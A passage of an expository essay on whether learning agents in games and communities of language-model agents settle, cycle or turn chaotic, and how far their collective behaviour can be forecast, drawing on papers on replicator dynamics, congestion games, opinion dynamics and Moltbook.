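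The friends are still easy to predict. Every three changes of plan bring them back to where they began, so if they start from curry, they will be on sushi after 1,000 changes. Clashing goals can leave a group without an objective, but they don't by themselves make it hard to forecast. In the mathematics of learning in games, that difficulty comes from agents who keep adjusting to one another.

### Games that settle and games that cycle

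A *game* specifies the payoff each player gets from every combination of actions. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can do better by changing only their own behaviour. The simplest model of how a population might get there, or fail to, is the *replicator equation*:

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\left[(Ax)_i - x^{\mathsf T}Ax\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of the population using action $i$, and $A$ is a table of payoffs. The first term in brackets is the average payoff of action $i$ against the present population, and the second is the population's average payoff. An action therefore spreads if it does better than average. Biologists use the equation to model competing species. *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2022) treats it as the continuous-time version of *multiplicative weights update*, a standard learning algorithm that makes an action more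 likely the higher its past payoffs.

Each learner on its own is a reasonably good optimizer. If the payoffs of its actions never changed, it would settle on the best one. But in a game, an action's payoff depends on what the other agents do, so it can change as they learn.

Suppose people meet in pairs in a corridor and each gets 1 if both keep to the same side and 0 if they bump into each other. If a share $x$ keeps left, the equation becomes

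$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)(2x-1)$$

Everyone ends up on whichever side, left or right, more than half keep to at the start. The average payoff, $x^2 + (1-x)^2$, never falls during this process, so it is a potential function. In 1996, the economists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley gave the name *potential games* to games in which a single function changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever only that player switches. In a potential game with finitely many outcomes, players who take turns switching to something better must eventually stop.

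The potential doesn't have to measure anything the players want. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a potential game, and its potential is highest when both players defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. In the sense used here, the pair has a group objective that neither player shares.

Rock-paper-scissors has the same circular structure as the friends' dinner plans. Let a win pay $a$, a tie 1 and a loss 0, so that $a = 2$ gives the incentives of the children's game. From the replicator equation one can work out how the product of the three shares changes:

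$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln(x_R\, x_P\, x_S) = (a-2)(1-3s), \qquad s = x_R x_P + x_P x_S + x_S x_R$$

The factor $1 - 3s$ is zero when the shares are equal and positive otherwise. In the children's game, $a - 2$ is zero, so the product never changes and the population goes round a closed loop. If a win is worth less than 2, the population spirals outwards. If it is worth more, the product rises until all three shares are equal and play settles, so a circular pattern of who beats whom is not enough to keep a group moving.

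People in laboratories behave somewhat like this. In *An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, groups of 12 played 100 rounds with different values of $a$. The Nash equilibrium is one third of each move at every value, but the groups strayed far from equal shares more often at $a = 1.1$ than at 2 or 4. *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014) reports persistent cycles in such groups. Thinking ahead doesn't necessarily stop the cycling. *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning* (Frey and Goldstone, 2013) reports cycles in a related game that rewards players for thinking exactly one step further than the others.

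### Games with random payoffs

Loops are still easy to forecast. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, asked what happens in games with many possible moves. Their two players, Alice and Bob, choose among 50 moves each. Every player keeps a score $Q_i$ for each move and plays it with probability $x_i$:

$$x_i = \frac{e^{\beta Q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta Q_k}}, \qquad Q_i(t+1) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(t) + \Pi_i(t)$$

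$\Pi_i$ is what move $i$ would earn on average against the opponent's current mix of moves. The *memory loss* $\alpha$ sets how quickly a player discounts old payoffs. At $\alpha = 0.01$, a payoff from 100 steps ago still counts about 37% as much as the newest one, and at $\alpha = 1$ only the newest counts. The *intensity of choice* $\beta$ sets how strongly a player favours moves with high scores. At $\beta = 0$ the player picks at random.

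Galla and Farmer drew the payoffs at random and then left them fixed. A large game has too many payoffs to study the effect of each. Chan and Galla (2026), in *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game*, trace the alternative to the ecologist Robert May, who described large systems by a few statistics of their interactions and asked how a typical system behaves. The most important statistic here is the *payoff correlation* $\Gamma$. At $\Gamma = -1$ the players' payoffs always add up to zero, at $\Gamma = 0$ they are unrelated, and in a two-player game $\Gamma = 1$ means that both players always get the same payoff.

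When Alice and Bob forgot quickly and had nearly opposite payoffs, their mixtures of moves settled. When they had long memories and unrelated payoffs, the mixtures usually kept changing, in a repeating cycle or chaotically. In the most complicated runs, a player could choose a move often for a while, and then its probability could fall as low as $10^{-72}$. The payoffs changed little for long periods, with bursts of large changes in between, rather like prices in financial markets.

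Galla and Farmer also considered whether an observer could predict play better than the players can. If play follows a cycle or a simple chaotic pattern, the observer can find a similar moment in the past and use what came next as a prediction. But when the pattern has many independent directions of movement, similar moments hardly ever recur, and no reasonable amount of data is enough. They conjecture that some games cannot be learned by any method that relies on past play.

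### More players need more forgetting

Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the model to $p$ players. For uncorrelated payoffs and a very large number of moves, they found that play has a unique stable outcome only if

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} > \sqrt{e(p-1)}$$

on a scale that allows for the number of moves. The threshold is 1.65 for two players, 4.95 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred.

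One can see where it comes from in the case of two players. Write $r = \beta/\alpha$, and scale the probabilities so that they average 1 across the moves. If play has settled, the scores are constant, which requires

$$\ln x_i = r\,\Pi_i + \text{constant}$$

Since the payoffs are random, the values of $\Pi_i$ follow a bell curve across the moves. Its variance is $q$, the average of the squared probabilities, because an opponent who concentrates on a few moves makes the differences between one's own options larger. The logarithm of $x_i$ therefore has variance $r^2 q$. For a quantity of this kind with an average of 1, the average square is $e^{r^2 q}$. But the average square is $q$ itself, so settled play must satisfy

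$$q = e^{r^2 q}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{\ln q}{q} = r^2$$

The left side of the second equation has a maximum of $1/e$, at $q = e$. If $r^2$ is larger, there is no solution, so a settled outcome of this kind requires $\alpha/\beta$ to be at least $\sqrt{e} \approx 1.65$. Uneven play by Bob gives Alice stronger reasons to play unevenly, which gives Bob stronger reasons in turn. Only forgetting counteracts this feedback, and below the threshold it is too weak to balance it. With $p$ players the variance of the payoffs is $q^{p-1}$, so each additional player strengthens the feedback.

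Forgetting restores stability, but it also weakens players' preferences among moves. At the threshold, the logarithm of a move's probability has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{p-1}$. With two players, a move one standard deviation above the middle is about 2.7 times as likely as one in the middle. With ten players the factor is only 1.4, and it shrinks further as $\alpha/\beta$ rises. So when play settles in a large group of this kind, nobody has learned to prefer one move very much to another, and an observer can forecast the group mainly because its members hardly respond to their payoffs.

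(One of the paper's figure captions puts the boundary moving towards lower values of $\alpha/\beta$ as players are added. The formula and the main text have it moving towards higher values, which is what makes the unstable region grow.)

The formula assumes that each player has a practically unlimited number of moves, but Sanders and colleagues could simulate only small games, because ten players with ten moves each would need a hundred billion payoffs. They tried two to five players and ran each setting from 500 random starting states. With five players they could simulate only four moves each, and those games were somewhat more stable than the theory predicts. Two-player games with 50 moves matched the theory well.

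### Opposed payoffs and aligned payoffs

Below the threshold, players' behavior depends on $\Gamma$. When payoffs are opposed ($\Gamma < 0$), play cycles or becomes chaotic. In Sanders and colleagues' examples with three players, 20 moves, $\beta = 0.05$ and $\Gamma = -0.5$, play soon settled at $\alpha = 0.1$, repeated itself at 0.038 and was mildly chaotic at 0.037. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the probability of a single move could vary by a factor of $10^{20}$.

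Conflict alone doesn't explain the chaos, however. Two players with exactly opposite payoffs settle down if they forget at all, at least when both adjust gradually. The unstable region grows as $\Gamma$ rises from −1 towards 0. With three players, even a zero-sum game becomes chaotic if their memories are long enough.

When payoffs are aligned, chaos is rare. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in the preprint of the same paper, ran each of their games from 100 different starting points. They often saw cycles when payoffs were weakly aligned and memories were long. With strongly aligned payoffs, play settled, but the same game could settle in many different places depending on where it started. Some runs also looked chaotic for a long time before suddenly settling.

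At the top of the scale, $\Gamma = p - 1$, all players get the same payoff as each other in any given outcome, so they share a goal completely. An observer who knows this can predict that they will settle but not where. In the corridor, the smallest example, everybody wants to avoid collisions, but that doesn't determine which side they take. In a game with many resting places, the players may stop at a poor one because no single change improves on it. A shared goal therefore gives a group an objective but doesn't make it a competent optimizer, and step 1 of the argument requires both.

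Chan and Galla found broadly the same three patterns with a very large number of players and only two actions each. In their model, every player meets every other and uses the same action against all of them. Depending on memory loss and on how opposed the payoffs are, the players settle into the only resting state, settle into one of many, or never settle. So a typical large group may not settle even when each player has only two choices.

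### A game that can run any program

Some games are hard to predict even for someone who knows the starting state exactly. Andrade and colleagues proved that replicator dynamics can simulate any Turing machine, given a suitable table of payoffs.

The proof starts from equations that Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda and Daniel Peralta-Salas built while studying fluid flow. The equations describe a point moving over the surface of a sphere in 18-dimensional space, with a velocity that is a polynomial in its coordinates. The point's starting position encodes a program's input, and the program halts with a particular output if and only if the point enters a particular region.

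To turn this into a game, Andrade and colleagues first extended the equations to the space around the sphere by adding the term $x_i(1 - \|x\|^2)$ to the velocity. This term is zero on the sphere, so it doesn't affect the computation, and elsewhere it pulls the point towards the surface. They then shifted the sphere so that all its coordinates are positive, because shares of a population can't be negative.

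The last step is to treat each product of coordinates in the polynomials, such as $x_1^2 x_2$, as a separate variable. The growth rate of $x_1^2 x_2$ is twice the growth rate of $x_1$ plus that of $x_2$, which is a weighted sum of other products. In the replicator equation, an action's growth rate is likewise a weighted sum of shares, minus the average. Each product can therefore become an action in a game, and one extra action makes the shares add up to 1. The translation is exact, so the population's mixture of actions enters a certain region if and only if the program halts.

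So no algorithm can tell, for every starting mixture in such a game, whether play will ever reach a given region, for the same reason that no algorithm can tell which patterns in the Game of Life die out. Andrade and colleagues conclude that convergence to equilibrium is also undecidable in general, because it is a special case of reaching a region. That doesn't follow from the theorem alone, since a special case of an undecidable problem can be decidable, and their proof doesn't place an equilibrium inside the region that marks a halted program.

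Their upper bound on the number of actions in the game is $\binom{76}{18} + 1$, or about 125 quadrillion, though they expect that far fewer would do. The proof also needs continuous time and exact shares. Multiplicative weights update moves in separate steps, and the errors from those steps build up, so they could show only that it can simulate computations of any length fixed in advance. They left open whether it can simulate every computation. A finite number of agents with finite memories has finitely many states, so, as with a ring of cells, nothing about its future is strictly undecidable.

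The theorem still shows that sensible learning by each agent does not guarantee orderly behaviour by the group. The agents in this game each learn sensibly, but their joint behaviour can be as complicated as anything a computer can do.

### Are real games like these?

Andrade and colleagues' game is too contrived to arise by accident, while random games are unrealistic in the opposite way because they have too little structure. A shopkeeper who asks £10.00 earns nearly the same as one who asks £10.01, but in a random game the payoffs of any two moves are unrelated. Real games have structure of this kind, and some of it should make learning easier.

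It is also unclear which side of the threshold real learners fall on. Galla and Farmer used figures from experiments in which people played simple games to get a pooled estimate of $\alpha/\beta \approx 0.03$. That is far below 1.65, on the chaotic side, unless the game is close to zero-sum. But the estimate varied widely between games, and the players had few moves to choose from. The ratio also depends on the units used to measure payoffs, so comparing it with a threshold for large random games is rough at best. Galla and Farmer advise caution about extrapolating.

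A better test is a game with realistic structure and a potential function, where learning is, in theory, most likely to succeed. In a *congestion game*, people choose among shared resources that get worse as more people use them, such as two roads into a city. All the drivers want to avoid traffic, and each one's attempts to save time lower the same potential function.

Let $x$ be the share of drivers on the first road and $b$ the share at which both roads take equally long. If everybody learns by multiplicative weights update at the same speed, the share on the next day is

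$$x' = \frac{x}{x + (1-x)\,e^{a(x-b)}}$$

where $a$ combines the learning speed with the amount of traffic. Metaxas and Sapsis (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events*, cite the exact limit of stability for this rule. Traffic settles at $b$ if $a$ is at most $2/(b(1-b))$, which is about 9.5 for $b = 0.3$.

Above the limit, the drivers overreact. Suppose $b = 0.3$, $a = 20$, and 40% of drivers start on the first road. That is slightly too many, so only 8% use it the next day. The road then looks very attractive, so 87% use it the day after, and almost nobody does the day after that. The drivers overshoot the lowest point of their potential function, as Flint's program does when its steps are too large.

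This can also happen when drivers react differently from one another. In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) allowed any mixture of learning speeds and starting beliefs. They proved that traffic settles if everyone learns slowly enough, and becomes chaotic if everyone learns fast enough and the roads differ. They use Li and Yorke's definition of chaos, in which many pairs of trajectories repeatedly come arbitrarily close and move apart again. One of their simulations produced chaos with 999 types of driver.

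The learning algorithm isn't essential to chaos either. In *The Emergence of Chaos in Population Game Dynamics Induced by Comparisons*, Bielawski, Cholewa and Falniowski (2024) studied two-action games in which it pays to do what others don't. These are also potential games. For every such game, they constructed a rule for copying more successful people that leads to chaos when enough time passes between rounds of changes. Some of these rules are artificial, but others only slightly modify a standard model of imitation.

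A shared interest, then, doesn't guarantee even that play will settle. The drivers also have to adjust slowly enough.

### What stays predictable

The average traffic over many days is easy to forecast even in the chaotic case. Rearranging the drivers' rule gives

$$\ln\frac{x'}{1-x'} = \ln\frac{x}{1-x} - a(x-b)$$

If one adds this up over $T$ days, the terms in between cancel, and

$$\bar{x} - b = \frac{1}{aT}\left[\ln\frac{x_0}{1-x_0} - \ln\frac{x_T}{1-x_T}\right]$$

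where $\bar{x}$ is the average share on the first road. The bracket stays bounded, because the rule keeps $x$ away from 0 and 1, so the difference shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. Bielawski and colleagues (2025) proved the corresponding result for mixed populations. The long-run average is the equilibrium share $b$ whatever the learning speeds and starting beliefs, although a single type of driver may have quite a different average.

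That doesn't make the chaos harmless. With suitable units, the total cost to all drivers on a given day is

$$(1-b)x^2 + b(1-x)^2 = b(1-b) + (x-b)^2$$

The first term on the right is the cost at equilibrium. When the average of $x$ is $b$, the average of the second term is the variance of the traffic, so swings in traffic raise the drivers' average cost. Someone who forecast the average share correctly would still be wrong to assume that costs would be at their equilibrium level.

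A more general guarantee is based on *regret*, which is how much more an agent would have earned by sticking to the best single action throughout. A *no-regret* learner is one whose regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever the others do. If every agent is a no-regret learner, the long-run frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*, which are frequencies at which no agent would gain by committing in advance to one action.

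How much this helps a forecaster depends on the game. In two-player rock-paper-scissors, each player must play every move a third of the time in the long run. In the corridor, the condition is met if everyone keeps left, if everyone keeps right, or if the whole population changes sides every other day. For the drivers, the condition is very restrictive, and Bielawski and colleagues (2025) explain that it would put them close to equilibrium on almost every day. The chaotic drivers don't meet it because their regret doesn't vanish. Multiplicative weights update has the no-regret guarantee only if agents reduce their learning speed over time, and these drivers keep theirs fixed. That may be reasonable, since people whose circumstances keep changing have good reason to keep learning.

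In *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2026) study how often the two-road system visits each state. They look for a distribution of states that the update rule leaves unchanged and that typical trajectories reproduce over time. From this distribution they can calculate long-run averages of payoffs, total cost and regret, as well as traffic, even when they can't predict the state on a distant day.

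But there may be more than one such distribution. For some settings, Bielawski and colleagues (2026) find that chaotic and regular behaviour coexist in the same game, so the frequencies depend on the drivers' starting state. Metaxas and Sapsis get a similar result when drivers also remember the risk of a rare disaster on one of the roads. The equilibrium can then be stable while other starting states lead to a repeating cycle or to chaos. The average traffic converges to its equilibrium value in every case, so it can't be used to tell these behaviours apart.

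## Can a group without an objective be forecast without simulating it?

Anyone who knows the two roads can forecast the drivers' average traffic without a simulation, so step 4 of the argument is too strong as stated. Two objections to Yudkowsky's airport example make the same point more generally, by describing outcomes that are easy to predict even though nothing is aiming for them.

A pinball ends up in the hole although nobody can calculate its path. According to AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold every time it hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an error that began at the size of an atom is as large as the disks. A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* attributed the predictable ending to friction rather than gravity. Like a ball in a bowl, the pinball loses energy until it comes to rest. Systems that do this are called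 *dissipative*.

Another reader thought that pinball differs from chess. If we know the chance of a bounce to the left or right at each disk, we can prove that the ball reaches the bottom without thinking about where it will end up. The reader claimed that for Kasparov, we need to know that he is trying to win as well as the chances of each move. The chances of every move in every position would also determine his chance of winning, but nobody has such a list for chess, and knowing his goal makes it unnecessary.

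The other objection comes from a 2012 discussion thread, *Seq Rerun: Belief in Intelligence*. Nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but the share of heads in many tosses will be close to 50%, and the coin is presumably not an intelligent optimizer. This is the *law of large numbers*. In $N$ independent tosses, the share of heads has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{N}}$$

which is 5 percentage points for 100 tosses and 0.05 points for a million.

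The coin forecast is reliable partly because it is so broad. About 96% of possible sequences of 100 tosses contain between 40 and 60 heads, so the forecast rules out only about 4% of them. By contrast, the passenger's forecast about the driver rules out nearly every place in the city. Broad forecasts like the coin one are still useful enough for insurers to make a living from them.

The law also depends on independence, which groups of interacting agents lack. Suppose any two tosses have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the share of heads is then

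$$\frac{1}{4}\left[\frac{1}{N} + \rho\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)\right]$$

Only the first term shrinks as the group grows. With a correlation of only 0.01, the average of a million tosses is about as unpredictable as the average of 100 independent ones. So a forecast of agents who copy one another has to account for the copying.

### Replacing the neighbours by their average

A *mean-field model* does this by replacing the individual influences on an agent by their average. Suppose many agents each answer A or B, and let $m$ be the share answering A minus the share answering B. In the next round, each agent answers A with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \tanh Km)$, where $K$ measures how strongly agents follow the majority. In a large group, the balance then changes from $m$ to $\tanh Km$, and it stays put only if

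$$m = \tanh Km$$

If $K$ is 0.8, the only solution is $m = 0$, so the group ends up evenly split wherever it starts. If $K$ is 1.5, an even split still solves the equation, but a small majority grows by about half in each round. It stops growing when $m$ reaches 0.86 or $-0.86$, with 93% of the agents on one side.

We can find this with a calculator, without simulating anyone. If the group starts with a clear majority, we can also predict which side wins. If it starts evenly split, the model still predicts a 93% majority, but chance decides whether it is for A or B. Like the coarse descriptions of cellular automata, a mean-field model keeps a few features and drops the rest, but it is usually only approximately right.

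### Weather and climate

Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, note that we can often find the statistical law relating a disturbance to its effects even when we can't predict the effect of any particular disturbance. Similarly, nobody can forecast the weather for a given day next year, but we can be sure next July in Paris will be warmer than next January.

The climate is the average of the weather, and a balance constrains that average in a way that no single day is constrained. In the long run, the Earth has to radiate as much energy as it absorbs from the sun:

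$$\frac{S}{4}(1-\alpha) = \sigma T^4$$

Here $S$ is the strength of sunlight, about 1,361 watts per square metre, $\alpha \approx 0.3$ is the share the Earth reflects, and $\sigma$ is a physical constant. The solution is $T \approx 255$ kelvin, or −18°C. The actual average surface temperature is about 33 degrees higher because of greenhouse gases, which the equation leaves out. The equation is still useful for rough estimates, such as that 1% more sunlight would warm the planet by about 0.6 degrees, regardless of today's weather.

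Detailed climate forecasts use simulation, but modellers only need accurate data on the conditions that shape average weather, such as sunlight and the composition of the air, not on today's weather. For a group of agents, the corresponding conditions are how each member responds to its inputs and who communicates with whom.

### Ten thousand communities of language models

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a simple rule can forecast groups of language models. The experiments covered more than 10,000 communities, most with 32 agents. Each community discussed one question with two possible answers, either a competition mathematics problem or a political statement to agree or disagree with. Every agent had its own persona or field of expertise, and a network determined which agents it heard from and whether each contact was friendly or unfriendly. In each of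 eight rounds, the agents read their contacts' latest messages, answered the question again and sent a short message with one reason.

The rule ignores what the messages say. Write $s_j = +1$ if agent $j$ currently gives the first answer and −1 if it gives the second. The probability that agent $i$ gives the first answer next is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-h_i}}, \qquad h_i = a\sum_{\text{friendly}} s_j + b\sum_{\text{unfriendly}} s_j + g_i$$

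where $g_i$ is the agent's own leaning, which El and colleagues estimated from its persona and the question. Suppose $a = 1$ and an agent has no leaning and three friendly contacts. If all three give the first answer, the agent will give it too with a probability of 95%. If only two do, the probability is 73%.

The researchers fitted the weights to part of the data, separately for each of four models and each kind of question. Friendly contacts always attracted, with a weight $a$ between 0.99 and 3.03. Unfriendly contacts mostly attracted too, but less strongly, and their weight $b$ was clearly negative in only one of the eight cases. The researchers also tried a version in which unfriendly contacts repel as strongly as friendly ones attract. That assumption seems sensible, but for some models it produced forecasts hardly better than chance.

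Agents seldom changed their answers, so a forecaster could be right most of the time by always predicting no change. El and colleagues therefore used *balanced accuracy*, which gives equal weight to agents that switched and agents that didn't, and to both answers. Predicting no change from one round to the next scores 50% on this measure. The ranges below cover the four models, on questions not used for fitting.

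| Questions | Next round | Whole run | Whole run, if nobody ever changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 75–86% | 67–77% | 59–65% |
| Mathematical | 76–86% | 61–69% | 53–62% |

So the rule forecasts the next round well, but over a whole run it does only 4 to 13 points better than assuming that nobody changes.

The two rows also bear on whether an objective makes a community easier to forecast. A mathematics problem has a right answer to find, unlike a political statement, and in all four models majorities moved from wrong to right more often than the reverse. Yet the rule forecast the mathematical runs slightly less well than the political ones. The comparison isn't clean, because the two kinds of community also differed in other ways, such as their personas. The rule also ignores the correct answer, which a forecaster who had solved the problem could bet on.

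The forecasts of overall outcomes were better. El and colleagues sorted communities into five types, based on whether they began with a clear majority and whether a majority lasted, dissolved, switched sides or formed later. They ran the fitted rule, including its randomness, from the agents' actual first answers and compared the predicted share of each type with the actual share. The shares differed by an average of about 3 percentage points for mathematics and about 5 for politics, and by 10 at most.

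They also ran each set-up four times, with the same personas, network and question. The four runs often ended up as different types, so no forecast made from the set-up alone could have been right every time. As with the evenly split group in the mean-field model, the mix of outcomes was predictable, but the outcome of a single community was only partly so.

Forecasting a whole run this way still means applying the rule round by round. In that sense it is a simulation, but a much simpler one, with a short sum in place of an agent's reading and writing. The forecaster also needs earlier runs to learn from. For the mathematics problems, El and colleagues fitted the rule for each model to 640 communities.

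The rule also worked on kinds of network it had not been fitted to, and its accuracy was similar with newer models. In a community of 64 agents, half running GPT-5.6-sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it was 80–82% accurate for the next round and 67–70% for the whole run. But on the mathematics problems, a cruder mean-field model, which ignores who talks to whom and has every agent respond to the average of the whole community, was more accurate over whole runs, at 71% against 67%.

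### Tipping points from single agents

With some groups, one can skip the rounds altogether. Suppose each person in a very large random network has five contacts and shares a post once at least two of them have. A fraction $\rho_0$ of people share it at the start. Let $q$ be the chance that a given contact has shared it in the end. That contact either started with the post or has at least two sharers among its four other contacts, so

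$$q = \rho_0 + (1-\rho_0)\left[1 - (1-q)^4 - 4q(1-q)^3\right]$$

The smallest solution is the fraction of people the post eventually reaches. If 5% of people share it at the start, it stops at about 12%, but if 5.2% do, the small solution no longer exists and the post reaches everyone. The *tipping point* is at about 5.1%, and we can find it without following individual people.

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) applied a more general version of this equation to networks of 1,000 language-model agents. An agent saw one of four political posts and learned that $m$ of the $k$ accounts it followed supported the post. It then decided whether to share the post, and decided again whenever another account it followed shared it.

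To predict the result, they first measured a single agent's *response function*, $f(m,k)$, the probability that it shares the post when $m$ of its $k$ contacts have. They asked the model 200 times for each combination of $m$, $k$ and post. Since an agent gets a fresh chance each time another contact shares, the probability that it has shared by the time $m$ contacts have is

$$1 - \prod_{m'=1}^{m}\left(1 - f(m',k)\right)$$

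For example, if the first sharing contact persuades it with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.3, the total is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.37$.

The predictions, including the tipping points, closely matched full simulations with a language model behind every agent. In one random network where agents had an average of five contacts, about 6% to 21% of agents had to share a post initially for it to reach half of them, depending on the post. Two of the posts spread slightly earlier than predicted.

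The prediction failed when Baumann and Starnini ignored the number of contacts each agent had. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post almost never shared it, but one that saw 20 of 100 do so shared it with a probability between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. They averaged these probabilities over all the numbers of contacts in a network, so that only the fraction of sharers mattered. On a network with a few very well-connected agents, the averaged version predicted that a post would spread widely from a vanishingly small fraction of agents, when it needed 4% to 13% of them. The average gave far too much weight to the well-connected agents, which share a post after a smaller fraction of their contacts have shared it.

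On a sparse network, the forecast erred in the opposite direction for one post, about gun rights. Agents with three contacts shared it 82% of the time when one of those contacts had shared it, compared with at most 23% for the other posts. The averaged response hid this high rate, so the forecast missed a cascade that reached most of the network. Baumann and Starnini show that no correction based on the network alone can fix such errors, because even their direction depends on the post.

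This success is less surprising given that the agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, so the response function described them completely. Measuring that function took about two million queries per post. Simulating one cascade on these networks takes at most about 6,000, because each agent needs to decide at most once per contact. The measurement therefore uses as many queries as more than 300 cascades, and saves queries only when forecasting many networks or starting points. The experiments also used only one small model, mistral:7b, and one prompt.

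Even so, step 4 is false for these agents. They have no objective as a group, but a forecaster who has measured one of them can predict, without running the group, whether a post will become popular.

### Is a fitted energy a group objective?

Someone might reply that these groups had an objective after all, and that the forecasters merely found it. El and colleagues derive their rule from an *energy*, a measure of social pressure that is low when agents agree with their friendly contacts, disagree with their unfriendly ones and follow their own leanings:

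$$E = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\sum_j J_{ij}s_is_j - \sum_i g_is_i$$

$J_{ij}$ is 1 for a friendly tie, −1 for an unfriendly one and 0 for none. Agents tend to move towards states of lower energy, so the energy ranks outcomes, with the lowest energy at the top, and the group tends to move up the ranking. Under the definition used here, the group therefore has at least a weak objective.

The tendency toward lower energy is weak enough that a group can get stuck well above the minimum. For example, a group might consist of two sets of four agents, where each agent is friends with everyone in its own set and with one agent in the other. One set answers A and the other B. If the agents have no leanings, each tie adds −1 to the energy when the two agents agree and +1 when they disagree. There are 12 ties within the sets and 4 between them, so the energy is −12 + 4 = −8. If all eight agents agreed, it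 would be −16. But the first agent to change sides would disagree with three friends and agree with only one, raising the energy to −4, so the agents tend to stay where they are.

Agents sometimes switch by chance, and occasionally enough of them switch to bring the whole group into agreement. Someone who wanted agreement would ask one set of agents to switch together. The energy describes which way the agents tend to move, but nothing in the group looks for a way around the barrier.

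Many groups have no energy, because they go round in loops like the three friends choosing dinner. If Ann always copies Ben's answer, Ben always contradicts Ann's, and they take turns, they never settle. El and colleagues avoided this by making every tie mutual. Even then, the energy may not fall if everyone moves at once. If two friends disagree and each adopts the other's answer at the same moment, they swap answers and still disagree.

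Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, checked for loops of this kind in single agents. A system has *detailed balance* if, in the long run, it moves from any state to any other as often as it moves back. There is then a potential $V$ that satisfies

$$\ln\frac{P(f \to g)}{P(g \to f)} = V(f) - V(g)$$

One can test this on any three states. If a move from the first to the second is twice as likely as the reverse, and a move from the second to the third is three times as likely as the reverse, then a move from the first to the third must be six times as likely as the reverse. Ann and Ben would fail the test because they only go round their loop in one direction.

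In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-5 Nano a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A as 1 and Z as 26) and asked for another such word. In about 20,000 attempts, the model produced 645 different words. For 140 sets of three words, the researchers had measured moves between every pair, and these moves were consistent with detailed balance within the margin of error.

In a second experiment, an agent that drew on several language models proposed formulas to fit a set of data, each time starting from an earlier formula. Song and colleagues estimated a potential for each of 7,484 formulas. Differences in potential had a correlation of 0.92 with the observed moves from one formula to the next, but they had estimated the potential from those same moves, which makes agreement easier. They then searched for an explicit expression for the potential. Of the 9,769 moves with a probability above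 5%, about 70% lowered the potential given by this expression and 26% raised it.

The agent's task was to fit the data, but formulas with a low potential did not necessarily fit better. The potential describes where the agent tended to go, which differed from the goal people had set for it. The potential is therefore more useful for forecasting the agent, and the goal for judging its competence. These results come from single agents, so they don't establish that groups have detailed balance, particularly groups in which some members influence others but aren't influenced back.

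### Regularities among agents left to themselves

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, offers evidence from outside the laboratory. Like Reddit, it has posts, comments and votes, and it doesn't assign its users a common task. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments by about 185,000 active agents over eight months for *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*.

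Commenting follows steady patterns. A few posts attract many comments and most attract hardly any, as on human sites. A discussion's growth rate relative to its size falls roughly in inverse proportion to the post's age. De Marzo and colleagues compared posts from seven months, and all seven groups followed nearly the same curve. Someone who had measured the curve in February could have used it to forecast how attention would fade in August.

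Patterns seen in groups of people are a less reliable guide. A discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit, but only about six times as many on Moltbook. The number of agents active on Moltbook each week also changed sharply, peaking at about 124,000 soon after the launch and later falling to less than a tenth of that.

It is also unclear how independent Moltbook's agents are. A security firm found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered accounts, and the site could not check whether an agent was acting on its own.

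Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, studied what the agents wrote in the first weeks. They represented the meaning of each post as a list of numbers and averaged the lists for each day. The daily average almost stopped changing early on, while individual posts remained very different from one another. The agents hardly adapted to feedback or to the agents they talked to, and no lasting leaders emerged.

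The law of large numbers probably explains much of the steady average. If thousands of agents write without influencing one another, their differences cancel out, as they do in coin tosses. The average would be less dependable if the agents began to follow each other, as El and colleagues' agents did.

Small groups in closed conversation also show a regular pattern. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), Kong, Lai and colleagues let three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds with no topic, roles or rewards. They ran this three times with each of five models. The vocabulary kept growing, but the meaning soon stopped moving far from its starting point, and separate runs stayed fairly close in meaning. They tried 13 ways of restoring variety, including mixing models, changing prompts and training further, and none worked reliably. When they made one model's word choice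 extremely random, its vocabulary grew 36-fold but its range of meaning shrank.

An observer could therefore predict that a new conversation of this kind will narrow, but it is harder to predict by how much. Kong and colleagues fitted a simple curve to the first 50 rounds and used it to predict how far from its starting point each model would level off. The average error was 0.060 on their scale. The final distances averaged 0.192 with a standard deviation of 0.056, so guessing the average every time might have worked about as well.

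The narrowing doesn't seem to come from the group, since a similar pattern appeared when a single model talked to itself. The narrowing also doesn't make decisions predictable, because two discussions can stay close in meaning and still end in opposite recommendations, as the committees' discussions sometimes did.

### Agents that behave differently in company

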